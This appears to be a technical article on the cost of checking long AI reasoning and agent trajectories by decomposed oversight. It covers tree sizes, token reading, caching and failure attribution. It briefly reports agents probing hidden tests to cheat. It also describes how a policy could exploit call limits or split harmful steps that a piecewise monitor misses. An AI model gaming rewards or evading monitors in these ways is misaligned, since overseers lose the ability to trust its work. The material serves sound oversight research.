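# The cost of checking very long AI reasoning and agent runs by decomposition

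## What is a decomposed check, and why does the length of a trajectory matter?

In a decomposed check, an overseer judges a language model's long piece of work by splitting the task into many small questions, putting each one to a separate model call, and combining the answers into a verdict. The work may be a chain of reasoning, which the model writes out before it answers, or an agent run, in which the model acts through tools such as a command line or a web browser. These checks matter most during training, because a model that learns from a judge's verdicts will learn to produce whatever the judge approves of, including errors that the judge misses. Longer work costs more to check because it needs more questions, and each question requires another model call.

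### Reinforcement learning on a language model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, attempts a task. Each attempt is an episode, and the full record of its reasoning, actions and tool outputs is a trajectory. A grader scores the episode, normally with a single number called the reward, and training then updates the policy's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In GRPO, a widely used method, the policy attempts each task several times, and the update favours attempts that score above the group's average. The updated policy then produces the next batch of episodes.

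When a task has a known answer or a test suite, a program can supply the reward. For other tasks, a judge model often has to supply it. *ParaAgent* (2026), a method for training agents that make several tool calls at once, gets its reward for answers from a large open model. On 100 trajectories, this judge agreed with human labels on 89% of verdicts about quality, 83% about faithfulness and 81% about utility. That may well be good enough for training, but it still means that 11% to 19% of verdicts give a wrong signal.

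A reward that depends only on the result also doesn't measure how the policy reached it. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 1,300 agent attempts at 20 large programming tasks and scored only the final state of the machine. They audited the trajectories with the help of a judge model and found that 13.8% contained at least one move towards cheating, such as probing the hidden tests. None of the cheats they identified earned a reward, but only because the benchmark had several layers of defence.

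Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, injected faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk, including four types that leave the final reply unchanged. For these four types, a judge that saw only the request and the reply had the same input for the faulty run as for the clean one, so it could not tell them apart. When the same 14-billion-parameter model was told to check each step, it flagged every fault of these types and none of 100 clean runs. This result supports reading the trajectory, but it doesn't yet show that the reading should be divided among many calls.

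### The origin of decomposed oversight

That second idea predates today's reasoning models. Ought, a non-profit, studied it as factored cognition, which *AGISF Week 4*, a 2023 course summary, describes as breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned it into a training method called iterated amplification. A human expert with a question too large to answer alone poses subquestions one at a time to copies of the model, then writes the final answer after a fixed number of rounds. The model learns to give that answer directly, which makes it a better assistant when the process repeats with harder questions.

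The hope is that people can judge small pieces of a problem even when they can't judge the whole. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a large computer network. Nobody can assess the whole defence at a glance, but a person can split the problem into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. These can be split again until the question is whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

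Christiano and colleagues use the decomposition in this scheme only to produce the training signal, then discard it. The model may solve the task in an entirely different way, including by reasoning end to end. They thought this freedom was important because solving an interesting problem in independent pieces can be much less efficient than considering it whole. Their experiments trained the model to imitate answers, but they suspected that many important applications would instead derive a reward function from the expert and its assistants and train the model to maximise it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant in which a human with access to the model also inspects the model at intervals during training.

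The experiments covered only five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path in a graph, and used a hand-coded program in place of the human expert. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the true answers, using about twice the computation per question. That overhead is encouragingly low, but it is little evidence about long trajectories because each round used only one step of decomposition.

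It is an open question whether small, context-free contributions can add up to the solution of any hard problem. *AGISF Week 4* doubts it, pointing out that some tasks are inherently serial and that Garry Kasparov beat a large crowd of coordinated amateurs at chess. It still expects decomposition to be useful for verifying a system's output, which is all a decomposed check requires, even if decomposition fails as a way of solving problems.

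Applying the method to a trajectory produces a decomposition tree, in which each model call is a subcall. The leaves judge pieces of the trajectory directly, their parents combine the answers, and the root gives the verdict. OpenAI's 2021 work on summarising books used the same structure. A model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, and so on up to the whole book. According to *AGISF Week 4*, most of the results were good, though the method could miss the high-level plot. An overseer that reads a trajectory in pieces risks the same failure. For example, it could miss the harm in two steps that are harmless separately but harmful together.

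### Reasons to split the check

The answer to a small question is easier to trust, partly because a person can verify a sample of the answers, and partly because the subcall's context contains less that could mislead it. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested the second reason on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. When the prompt contained material that favoured a particular answer, step-by-step reasoning lost 11.3 percentage points of accuracy, while answering subquestions in separate contexts lost 3.6. Without that material, however, using separate contexts was less accurate, at 81.8% against 86.0% for step-by-step reasoning. These were short questions and a 2023 model, and the model was answering rather than judging, but the trade-off is likely to be general because isolating a subcall removes useful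 context along with the distractions.

Length also matters because a single judge may get worse as its input grows. In an end-to-end check, the alternative to a decomposed check, one call reads the whole trajectory. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, asked judges to pick the better of two agent trajectories. Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens (a token is a piece of text, on average a little shorter than an English word) and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. The longest trajectory in the set has 29,622 tokens, so an input above 32,000 must contain two long trajectories, and there cannot be many such pairs. Accuracy fell less steeply for judges that scored each trajectory separately.

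Results for stronger judges are mixed. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compares judges on a benchmark that pairs a long context with two candidate responses. A judge with 4 billion parameters fell from 78% accuracy at 4,000 tokens to 44% at 64,000, though the 44% is based on nine items. GPT-5.6 stayed near 81% throughout. But Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim, in *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*, found that eight reasoning models all fell to chance accuracy on logic problems as the chain of deductions deepened. The hardest problems filled 62,000 tokens. Depth and length increased together, so the result does not isolate the effect of length.

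At tens of thousands of tokens, length alone seems to be a weak argument against a frontier judge, at least when the question does not require a long chain of inference. It is a much stronger argument against cheaper judges. Every model also has a context window, the most text it can take in at once, and a trajectory longer than that cannot be checked end to end. The largest windows among the models that Desai and colleagues tested in 2026 held one million tokens.

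### How long trajectories are

The length of a pure reasoning trajectory depends heavily on how much effort the user requests. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, collects figures from the developers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash writes 4,600 tokens per competition mathematics problem at a low effort setting and 11,400 at a high one. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, writes about 50,000 tokens per coding task at its high setting and 75,000 at its maximum, which raises its score from 31.4% to 34.5%.

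Agent records are longer because they include what the tools return. The 32,370 completed runs behind *Interlock* (2026) average 84,293 tokens, 28 turns and 42 tool calls. *IdeaTrail* (2026) is a collection of 1,170 runs in which agents develop research ideas. Its runs average about 116,000 tokens each (the total divided by the number of runs), and the longest has 255,865.

*SWE-Marathon* reports much larger numbers, with a mean of 27.2 million tokens per run, a median of 7.6 million and a maximum of 877 million. These figures count all the tokens processed during a run, not the length of its final record. An agent calls its model once per turn, and each call normally includes the whole record so far. If a run adds 1,000 tokens per turn for 100 turns, the record reaches 100,000 tokens, but the calls together process 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 5 million. Desai and colleagues found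 that text written by the model made up only about 0.5% of their total, which works out at roughly 150,000 tokens per run, and that most of the rest came from processing the earlier record again. With the same model, the choice of scaffold (the software that manages the agent's calls) changed the median count by a factor of up to twelve.

The length of the record is the better measure for an overseer, which needs to see each event only once. Most of the record may still be irrelevant. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which only two actions, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent's workspace. The verdict depends on those two actions, but the overseer does not know in advance where they are.

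### Units of cost

The simplest measures of a check are the number of calls and the numbers of tokens read and written. To compare a check with training, it helps to convert these counts into floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that the hardware performs. For a model with N parameters, the usual estimate is about 2N operations per token read or written and about 6N per token trained on. *CWM* (2025), which describes a code model from Meta, gives the derivation. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives 2N. Training adds a backward pass, which takes another 4N because it computes gradients with respect to both the parameters and their inputs.

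*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) applies the rule to reinforcement learning, counting 2N per token for generating episodes and 6N per token for the update. Some methods also run a frozen reference copy of the policy over each episode to keep the policy from drifting too far. This adds 2N per token, and both *sGPO* (2026) and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) give a total of 10N.

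The running example is a trajectory of 100,000 tokens and a policy with 100 billion parameters. These are round numbers chosen for convenience, and the operation counts below are calculated from the rule, not measured.

| Step | Operations per token | Whole trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Generate the episode | 2N | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Run the reference copy (some methods) | 2N | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Update the policy | 6N | 6 × 10¹⁶ |
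| One reading by a judge of the same size | 2N | 2 × 10¹⁶ |

Without the reference copy, a single reading costs a quarter of what the episode itself cost.

The rule assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them, so N should be the number of active parameters. The rule also ignores attention, the operation by which each token draws on earlier ones, which takes more compute as the input gets longer. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an early source of the rule, treats attention's share as small while the input is well below twelve times the model's width (the length of the vector that represents each token). With a width of 8,192, attention adds about as much compute as the rule counts at 100,000 tokens, so reading the example trajectory in one call would take about double the compute shown in the table.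 For a piece of 4,000 tokens, attention adds about 4%. Many recent models use forms of attention that need less compute, which shrinks the difference.

Among the models in *SWE-Marathon*, written tokens cost two to six times as much as tokens read, though both take roughly the same number of operations. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, cost $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. The prices differ because the hardware can process a prompt's tokens in parallel, so one pass over the model's parameters serves thousands of them, whereas writing goes one token at a time and the chip must fetch the parameters from memory again for each. Providers narrow this gap by serving many users together, but they don't close it. Reasoning tokens count as written, so the higher rate also applies to any reasoning a judge does before it answers. At the Opus price, a subcall that reads 4,000 tokens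 and writes 500 costs about 3.3 cents, and the writing accounts for more than a third of that.

Wall-clock time depends on the tree's shape as well as its size, because leaves can run simultaneously but a parent has to wait for its children. If the training update has to wait for the reward, a deep tree can leave hardware idle even when the check uses few operations.

The last concept is prefix caching. As a model reads, it computes intermediate results for every token, known as keys and values, which it uses again when processing later tokens. The model keeps these results within a call, which is why *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) can count generation at only 2N per new token. A provider can also keep them between calls, so that a second call beginning with exactly the same tokens can load the stored results and compute only what is new. Agent runs depend on this to limit their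 cost. At $5 per million tokens, the input of an average *SWE-Marathon* run would cost about $135 without any discount, compared with about $4 for the text the model wrote. Providers charge less for cached input, but their terms differ so much that Desai and colleagues left cached prices out of their comparison.

A check can use a cache in the same way. Suppose an overseer asks 100 questions about the example trajectory and each subcall sees all of it. The subcalls read 10 million tokens without a cache, but with one they read the trajectory once and then 100 short questions, provided the trajectory comes before the question in each prompt. Christiano and colleagues did something similar in 2018, when they encoded each context once and reused the result for all the questions about it, which made training about ten times faster. Even with a cache, each new token must still attend to the stored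 prefix, and the stored results take up memory. The saving also shrinks when each leaf reads a different piece of the trajectory, because the subcalls then share little beyond their instructions.

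## How many subcalls does a decomposition tree need?

The number of subcalls depends on what the overseer divides. If it divides the trajectory into pieces and judges each one, the number grows in proportion to the trajectory's length. If it divides the question into subquestions, the number can grow exponentially with how many times it divides them further.

Two imaginary runs illustrate the difference. Run A has 50,000 tokens, about as many as GLM-5.3 writes for a coding task at its high setting. Run B has 5 million tokens, about twenty times as many as the longest record in *IdeaTrail*. All counts for these runs are calculated, not measured.

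### Dividing the text

Suppose the overseer cuts a trajectory of T tokens into pieces of c tokens and gives each piece to one leaf. That takes n = T/c leaves. If each parent combines the answers of b children, there are n/b parents on the first level, n/b² on the next, and so on up to the root. The total is

n + n/b + n/b² + … ≈ n·b/(b−1).

With c = 500 and b = 5, the two runs need these calls:

| Level | Run A | Run B |
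|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 100 | 10,000 |
| First level of parents | 20 | 2,000 |
| Second | 4 | 400 |
| Third | 1 | 80 |
| Fourth | | 16 |
| Fifth | | 4 |
| Sixth | | 1 |
| Total | 125 | 12,501 |

The formula gives 12,500 for run B. The extra call comes from rounding up, because 16 parents don't divide evenly into groups of five.

Run B is 100 times as long as run A and needs 100 times as many calls, but it has only twice as many levels of parents. If the calls on each level happen at the same time, run A takes four rounds and run B takes seven.

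Four fifths of the calls are leaves, so changing b, the number of children each parent combines, makes little difference. Run A needs 111 calls when b is 10 and 202 when b is 2. Piece size matters far more. With 4,000-token pieces, run A needs 17 calls and run B needs 1,563, provided that a leaf can reliably judge a piece of that size.

A parent needs a model call only when combining the answers takes judgement. If the rule is that one violation anywhere makes the run bad, ordinary code can apply it, and run A needs 100 calls instead of 125. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (Roy, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for long inputs built on this principle. Code splits the input into k equal parts, splits those again until every part is below a maximum size, and combines the model's answers for the smallest parts. With d rounds of splitting, the system makes exactly k^d + 1 calls, one for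 each of the smallest parts and one to identify the type of task.

Equal splitting can produce more leaves than necessary. With k = 5 and a maximum of 500 tokens, the system would have to split run B six levels deep, which gives 15,625 pieces of 320 tokens, 56% more than the 10,000 needed. Roy and colleagues prove that k = 2 minimises an upper bound on the cost. This bound allows for up to k times as many leaves as the text requires, which makes large values of k look worse. If the overseer cuts pieces to the right size from the start and uses model calls to combine the answers, k = 2 is the worst choice, because it nearly doubles the number of calls.

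Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) measured an early example of such a tree in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained GPT-3 to summarise passages of about 600 tokens, then groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, then groups of up to eight at higher levels. On average, a book produced about 200 leaves and 20 first-level parents, usually with two more levels above them. That comes to roughly 224 calls, close to the 222 that the formula gives for b = 10. Most of the computation was at the leaves, as the formula predicts.

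This tree could not run in four rounds, however, because the last leaf had to wait for the ones before it. A passage from the middle of a novel is hard to understand alone, so each call also received as many earlier summaries from its own level as would fit. Even with these summaries, the model made mistakes for lack of context. In *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, it summarised a request for the heroine's hand for a dance as a proposal of marriage. Mistakes also accumulated on the way up the tree, and people rated the summaries of whole books well below the summaries at any single step.

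An overseer checking an agent run faces the same choice. With the same number of calls, it can either judge each piece in isolation and finish quickly, or give each leaf call an account of what happened earlier and lose much of the parallelism.

Wu and colleagues also found that reading and summarising a book took a person more than 13 hours, over 50 times as long as one of the small tasks.

### Dividing the question

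An overseer can also start from the question and split it into smaller ones. "Did the agent follow its instructions?" might become five questions, each about a separate instruction, and each of these might split into five more. If every question splits into b others for d levels, the tree has b^d leaves.

A text tree also has about b^d leaves, but the length of the text determines d, because splitting stops once the pieces are small enough. Questions have no such stopping point. With b = 5, a question tree takes 156 calls in total with three levels of splitting, 19,531 with six, and about 12.2 million with ten. These numbers are the same for run A and run B.

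In theory, recursion gets its power from depth. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) shows that without recursion, a model whose context may grow polynomially with the size of the problem can solve only problems that take polynomial time. With deep recursion, it can solve problems that take exponential time. With a fixed number of levels of recursion, it can do no more than a model that summarises its old context as it goes. But an exponential-time problem still takes exponential work, however many calls share it, so an overseer with a limited budget could use little of the additional power.

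Some of the exponential growth comes from asking the same questions repeatedly. In one of the five puzzles that Christiano and colleagues used to test iterated amplification, the model is given 64 assignments and has to find the value of one variable. Each assignment sets a variable to a constant or computes it from two other variables. If each assignment depends on the two before it, a tree that expands every question has about 10 trillion leaves but only 64 different questions. An overseer that stores its answers needs to ask each question only once.

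In long reasoning, later steps often rely on earlier ones. An overseer can check each step once, assuming the steps it relies on are correct, rather than trace the conclusion back through every path. If every step passes, so does the conclusion. The number of calls then grows with the number of steps, as in a text tree. This works only if it is clear what each step relies on, which is usually the case in a mathematical argument but often not in an agent's log.

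Amplification is another way to avoid the expansion. It stores the answers to subquestions in the weights of a trained model. Each round expands only one level of the tree, but the model learns to answer slightly harder questions each time, so one level can eventually replace a deep tree. In the ten-level example, the trained model would answer five questions instead of the full tree making 12 million calls. Christiano and colleagues note that for all five of their puzzles, running the decomposition as an ordinary recursive program would have been inefficient.

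This saving requires training questions that cover every kind of subquestion that might come up, not just the questions of interest. However, the puzzles needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to decompose a question, compared with tens of millions of examples to learn the answers by ordinary supervised learning. A more serious problem for an overseer is that nobody looks below the first level when the check runs. If the model has learned a wrong answer to a subquestion, the expert may well build on it. A one-level check therefore saves subcalls only to the extent that the overseer already trusts the model's direct judgement on the subquestions.

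This trick helps much less with a text tree, because a model that summarises a book in one step still has to read the book. Wu and colleagues considered training such a model, but expected it to save little computation because most of the tree's computation was at the leaves.

All these counts also assume that the overseer knows how to split the task. If a model has to decide, the decisions take calls too. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method in which one call at each node decides whether to split the problem, and another either solves it or merges the answers of its children, so a tree with 125 nodes takes 250 calls. The subproblems can also use one another's answers, which turns the tree into a graph and makes some calls wait for others.

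In tests of the method with Llama 3 70B, splitting the problem helped only above a certain size. On a task that required joining letters taken from a list of words, with examples of the task in the prompt, splitting began to beat repeated attempts at the whole problem between 20 and 50 words. On a task that required replacing each word with its length and reversing the list, the threshold was between five and seven words. Stronger models will have higher thresholds, so an overseer that splits too eagerly may make extra calls that worsen its verdict.

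### What the check asks for

The number of leaves also depends on the task. With pieces of 500 tokens, and leaving out the parents, the counts are:

| Task | Run A | Run B | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one item that code can locate | 1 | 1 | Constant |
| Judge every piece | 100 | 10,000 | Linear |
| Compare every pair of pieces | 4,950 | 49,995,000 | Quadratic |

The number of subcalls stays constant only if the overseer knows what to look for. If the question is whether the agent deleted a particular file, code can search for the file's name and a single call can read the surrounding text. If the question is whether the agent did anything harmful, code has no specific word to search for. The leaves then have to read until one of them finds something, and if the run is clean they have to read all of it. Since most runs are presumably clean, searching for an unknown failure usually takes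 about as many subcalls as judging every piece.

A checker has to compare pairs of pieces when the problem lies in a combination, such as two claims that contradict each other or two steps that do harm only together. Since n pieces form n(n−1)/2 pairs, run B has 10,100 times as many pairs as run A. At $5 per million tokens, reading both pieces for every comparison would cost about $25 for run A and $250,000 for run B.

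In a text tree, any two leaves have a common ancestor, so 125 calls are enough to bring every pair of leaves in run A together, but the ancestor receives only what the calls below it passed up. Wu and colleagues describe this difficulty with novels, where small signs of growing love or resentment may each be too minor for a chapter summary but together form a major theme. In an agent run, a leaf's answer may omit a step that reads a password file because the step looks unremarkable. The parent then can't connect it with a later step that uploads data.

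Another option is to have the model label each piece and have code pair the pieces. With this method, the number of model calls Roy and colleagues need grows only linearly, because code can compare millions of labels with almost no compute. In the password example, one label could mark steps that handle secrets and another steps that send data out. Code would find the pieces with these labels, and a model would judge only those combinations. Somebody has to think of the labels beforehand, so the method can find every instance of a foreseen combination but is of little use against an unforeseen one.

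Meyerson and Qiu (2025), in *Position*, argue that anyone who builds a system out of many model calls should do this kind of asymptotic analysis, which describes how compute grows with the size of the problem. Their unit is a single model pass that produces one token, and they count its compute as the model's size times the length of its input. One of their examples is a program with many functions, some of which contain a bug. In the naive design, a tester and a fixer exchange the whole conversation history, and the fixer rewrites the entire program for each bug. In the focused design, the tester reads each function once and the fixer rewrites only the faulty ones.

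They find that the focused design reduces the fixer's cost by a factor of the number of bugs times the square of the number of functions. For a program as long as run A, with 100 functions of 500 tokens and 10 bugs, that factor is 100,000, ignoring constants. This overstates the saving, because they ignore caching and charge for the whole input again with every token the fixer writes. If the fixer reads its input once per bug, the factor is closer to the number of bugs times the number of functions, or 1,000.

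A more important assumption is that every function comes with a complete and correct description, so that a model can judge it without seeing the rest. Meyerson and Qiu acknowledge this, and suggest assuming that a good way to split the problem exists, calculating what it would save, and then deciding whether to look for one. Their calculation also leaves out model errors and any repeated calls to correct them. For agent runs, the main uncertainty is whether a good split exists. A step in a log has no specification, and whether it was right may depend on something the user wrote 100,000 tokens earlier.

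They also answer the objection that engineers could just minimise the cost of the system they have, replying that such improvements tend not to carry over to larger problems. Both sides seem to be partly right about the two runs. For run A, the size of the pieces and the price of the model may matter more than the growth rate, and someone might even pay for 4,950 comparisons. For run B, the growth rate matters most, since pieces eight times as large would still leave 780,625 pairs.

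### When the model designs the tree

The trees so far have had a fixed shape. In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), the main model determines the shape by writing code. The input is stored as a variable in a Python session, and the code can search the text, split it and send pieces to other model calls. A maximum recursion depth limits these calls. At depth 0, the model can write code but can't make subcalls. At depth 1, it can call ordinary models, and at greater depths a subcall can open its own session and make further subcalls. Recursion depth differs from the number of levels in a text tree, because one loop at depth 1 can launch thousands of leaves.

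Their tasks cover all three growth rates. S-NIAH is constant because the model only has to find a single phrase or number hidden in unrelated text, and GPT-5 handles it well without decomposition. OOLONG is linear because the model has to sort nearly every entry of a long list into categories and then answer a question about the totals. OOLONG-Pairs is quadratic because the model must list all pairs of users whose entries meet some condition. The inputs were 131,000 tokens for OOLONG and 32,000 for OOLONG-Pairs. The table gives the score out of 100 and the average cost per task. GPT-5 sent its subcalls to the cheaper GPT-5-mini, while Qwen3-Coder, an open model, called itself.

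| | GPT-5, OOLONG | GPT-5, Pairs | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) | 36.0 ($0.06) | 0.1 ($0.05) |
| Depth 0 | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) | 43.5 ($0.32) | 17.3 ($1.77) |
| Depth 1 | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) | 48.0 ($0.61) | 23.1 ($1.02) |
| Depth 2 | 56.5 ($1.10) | 65.5 ($0.33) | 26.0 ($1.03) | 19.0 ($1.61) |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) | 32.0 ($0.80) | 21.1 ($1.67) |

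Subcalls clearly helped GPT-5, especially on the pairs benchmark, though a run with subcalls usually cost two to three times as much as a single call. Going beyond depth 1 helped it further on pairs but hardly at all on OOLONG. For Qwen3-Coder, greater depth lowered scores on both tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its frequent syntax errors, which spread once the subcalls write code too. The pairs benchmark has only 20 tasks, so small differences in its scores mean little.

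The quadratic task took far fewer model calls than there were pairs to check. One of its inputs contains 787 entries, which make 309,291 pairs, and 33 cents would not pay for that many calls. In one logged run, Qwen3-Coder classified the entries in batches of 100, found that 131 users met the condition, and used code to list all 8,515 pairs of those users. Roy and colleagues built the same method into their system. Qwen3-Coder then had an answer, but it repeated the work five times with new subcalls, which brought the cost of the run to $1.12, and returned a different answer, which was wrong.

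For a simple task, GPT-5 made about ten subcalls, while Qwen3-Coder made hundreds or thousands, sometimes one for every line of the input. On OOLONG, Qwen3-Coder's correct runs averaged about 500 subcalls. If the calls divided 131,000 tokens evenly, ten calls would read about 13,000 tokens each and 500 calls would read about 260 each. Most of the gap may therefore come from the size of the pieces, which the model set. Zhang and colleagues had to add a warning to Qwen3-Coder's prompt telling it to put more text into each call.

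Costs also varied from run to run. The median run of a recursive model was cheaper than the median single call, but the mean was higher because a few runs were very long. For GPT-5 on OOLONG at depth 2, the mean cost was $1.10 and the standard deviation was $3.25. Zhang and colleagues warn of exploding subcall costs and leave the problem to future work.

For training, the mean matters because the developer pays for every check. A limit on calls or time would cut off the most expensive checks, and Zhang and colleagues suggest a timeout for the slowest cases. But the overseer would then have no verdict on the trajectories that were hardest to check. If those trajectories are approved by default, the policy could learn to produce trajectories that reach the limit.

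*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), a small reproduction of the same framework with two open models and 20 samples per condition, found larger problems with depth. On S-NIAH, DeepSeek v3.2's accuracy fell from 100% with a single call to 85% at depth 1 and 70% at depth 2, while the average time rose from 3.6 seconds to 89.3 and then 344.5. On OOLONG, Kimi K2 fell from 86.6% to 60.0% and then 55.0%. DeepSeek rose from 0% with a single call to 42.1% at depth 1, then fell to 33.7% at depth 2, but the 0% is misleading because the model had found the answers and stated them in the wrong format.

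On S-NIAH, DeepSeek took almost four times as long at depth 2 as at depth 1, although it used fewer tokens (20,100 against 25,200). Wang found that models made repeated calls to verify answers they already had. The implementation by Zhang and colleagues also ran subcalls one at a time, even when they were independent, so part of the delay is easy to fix.

The choice of decomposition can matter more than the depth. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems made of interdependent subproblems. A single call solved 38.7% of the problems and a recursive model at depth 1 solved 50.6%, but on the mathematics problems the single call solved 26.0% and the recursive model only 5.6%. They then added instructions to list the subproblems first, solve each in a separate call, verify the result and store it for later steps. With these instructions, the recursive model solved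 65.6% of all the problems and 32.0% of the mathematics problems.

Roy and colleagues go further and replace the model-written control program with a fixed one. They compared their fixed trees with recursive language models on four tasks, using nine open models. The fixed trees scored higher in 29 of the 36 comparisons and ran 3.3 to 4.1 times faster on average. An overseer that uses a fixed tree can calculate the number of calls before it starts, so it can budget for a whole batch of episodes. But its designers have to choose how to split the trajectory and combine the answers for each kind of check.

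## How much must each subcall read, and does the reading pay?

The number of calls is a good measure of cost only if the calls read similar amounts, as they do when each leaf judges its piece alone. If each leaf must also read the record before its piece, later leaves read more.

Some errors can be detected only by comparing a step with earlier ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) describes a text-game agent that declares a book ready to be placed. The step looks fine on its own, but an earlier step notes that the book wasn't there, and the agent still hasn't found it. A subcall that reads only the later step lacks the information to detect the error.

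### Rereading the earlier record

Suppose each leaf reads its own piece and everything before it. The first leaf reads c tokens, the second reads 2c and the last reads nc, so together they read

c(1 + 2 + … + n) = c·n(n+1)/2.

For run A, with 100 pieces of 500 tokens, this comes to about 2.5 million tokens, or 50 times the length of the run. For run B, with 10,000 pieces, it is 25 billion tokens, or 5,000 times the length. At $5 per million tokens, the reading would cost about $13 for run A and $125,000 for run B. Run B has 100 times as many leaves as run A, but in total they read 10,000 times as many tokens.

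Run B also exceeds the context window. A one-million-token window holds only the first 2,000 pieces, so the leaves checking the other 8,000 pieces could not read the whole earlier record.

Larger pieces reduce the total reading, which is roughly T²/(2c) for a run of T tokens split into pieces of c tokens. With 4,000-token pieces, the leaves of run B read 3.1 billion tokens. That is still about 625 times the length of the run, and each leaf has eight times as much to judge as it would with 500-token pieces.

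### Ways to read less

Prefix caching removes most of the repeated processing if the leaves go through the run in order. The model then processes about 50,000 fresh tokens for run A and 5 million for run B, plus the questions.

Attention still has to cover the stored text, however. By the earlier estimate for a model of width 8,192, attention over 5 million tokens would take about 50 times as much compute as the rest of the model's work. Providers also charge for cached tokens. At a tenth of the normal price, rereading run B would cost about $12,500 instead of $125,000, and the bill would still grow with the square of the run's length. Every subcall also still has the whole earlier record in its context, including anything that might mislead the judge.

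The overseer can also replace the earlier record with a summary. If the summary is 2,000 tokens long, the leaves read 250,000 tokens in run A and 25 million in run B, five times the length of each run. The reading stays this low only if the summary doesn't grow. If the overseer instead added a 50-token note for every piece, the notes would reach 500,000 tokens by the end of run B, and the leaves would read about 2.5 billion tokens of notes. But to keep the summary at a fixed length, the overseer must drop old information whenever it adds new information, before it knows which later steps will depend on what it drops. Rewriting a 2,000-token summary after every piece of run B would also produce 20 million tokens, which would cost $500 at $25 per million, four times the cost of the leaves' reading.

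The overseer can also give each leaf only the earlier pieces that its own piece depends on. If each leaf needs two earlier pieces, the total is 150,000 tokens for run A and 15 million for run B. A leaf judging the claim about the book would need only the step that looked for the book. Finding the right pieces is difficult, and in an agent's log it usually takes more model calls. If the overseer misses a dependency, the leaf does no better than if it had read its own piece alone.

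| What each leaf reads | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Its own piece | 50,000 | 5 million |
| Its piece and two earlier ones | 150,000 | 15 million |
| Its piece and a 2,000-token summary | 250,000 | 25 million |
| Everything so far | 2.5 million | 25 billion |

An experiment in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* measured how small a call's context can get. A model with 3.18 million parameters learned to evaluate positions on a four-by-four Go board by reproducing the search of an exact solver. When the model wrote the search as one long text, the longest context on 10,000 test positions was 16,356 tokens. When it could erase finished work and keep summaries, the longest was 595. When it passed each new board to a separate call that returned only "win" or "lose", the longest was 54. The version with separate calls was also the most accurate, reproducing the solver's search in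 91.8% of cases, compared with 71.0% with summaries and 73.4% with the single text.

Reducing the context from 16,356 tokens to 54 cuts the compute for attention by a factor of about 300 at the longest point. Total compute falls much less, because the rest of the model does the same work for each token. For this model, with a width of 256, the estimate above gives a sixfold cut in total compute at that point. With a width of 8,192, the same reduction in context would cut total compute by only about a seventh. Bounding the context therefore saves a large share of a big model's compute only when the alternative is a context of around 100,000 tokens or more. It also requires storing the keys and values of the calls that are waiting for an answer.

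The Go result may not carry over to logs, because a piece of a log, unlike a Go position, often lacks some of the information needed to judge it. Recursion doesn't shorten the input a call must read. In the same paper's experiment on logic puzzles, every subcall received the whole original puzzle as well as its own part. That takes little compute for a puzzle but a lot for a log of 5 million tokens.

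### Searching for the step that went wrong

Measurements of how much additional reading helps come mainly from failure attribution, the task of finding the step that caused an agent run to fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several model-driven agents with different roles take turns. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 logs come from one hand-designed system and range from 5 to 130 steps.

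Three experts labelled the agent at fault and the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This took them 84 hours, a little under half an hour per log. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels before they discussed them.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues compared three ways of searching a log with GPT-4o:

- All at once: one call reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
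- Step by step: the model receives the log one step at a time, together with the steps before it, and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this on that half until one step is left.

They also tried a hybrid, which finds the agent all at once and then goes step by step through that agent's actions. These are the results on the hand-built system, averaged over runs in which the judge knew the correct answer to the task and runs in which it did not:

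| Method | Tokens per log | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 17,106 | 57.02% | 4.39% |
| Binary search | 34,659 | 43.97% | 6.90% |
| Step by step | 87,720 | 35.96% | 7.90% |
| Hybrid | 149,177 | 57.02% | 12.28% |

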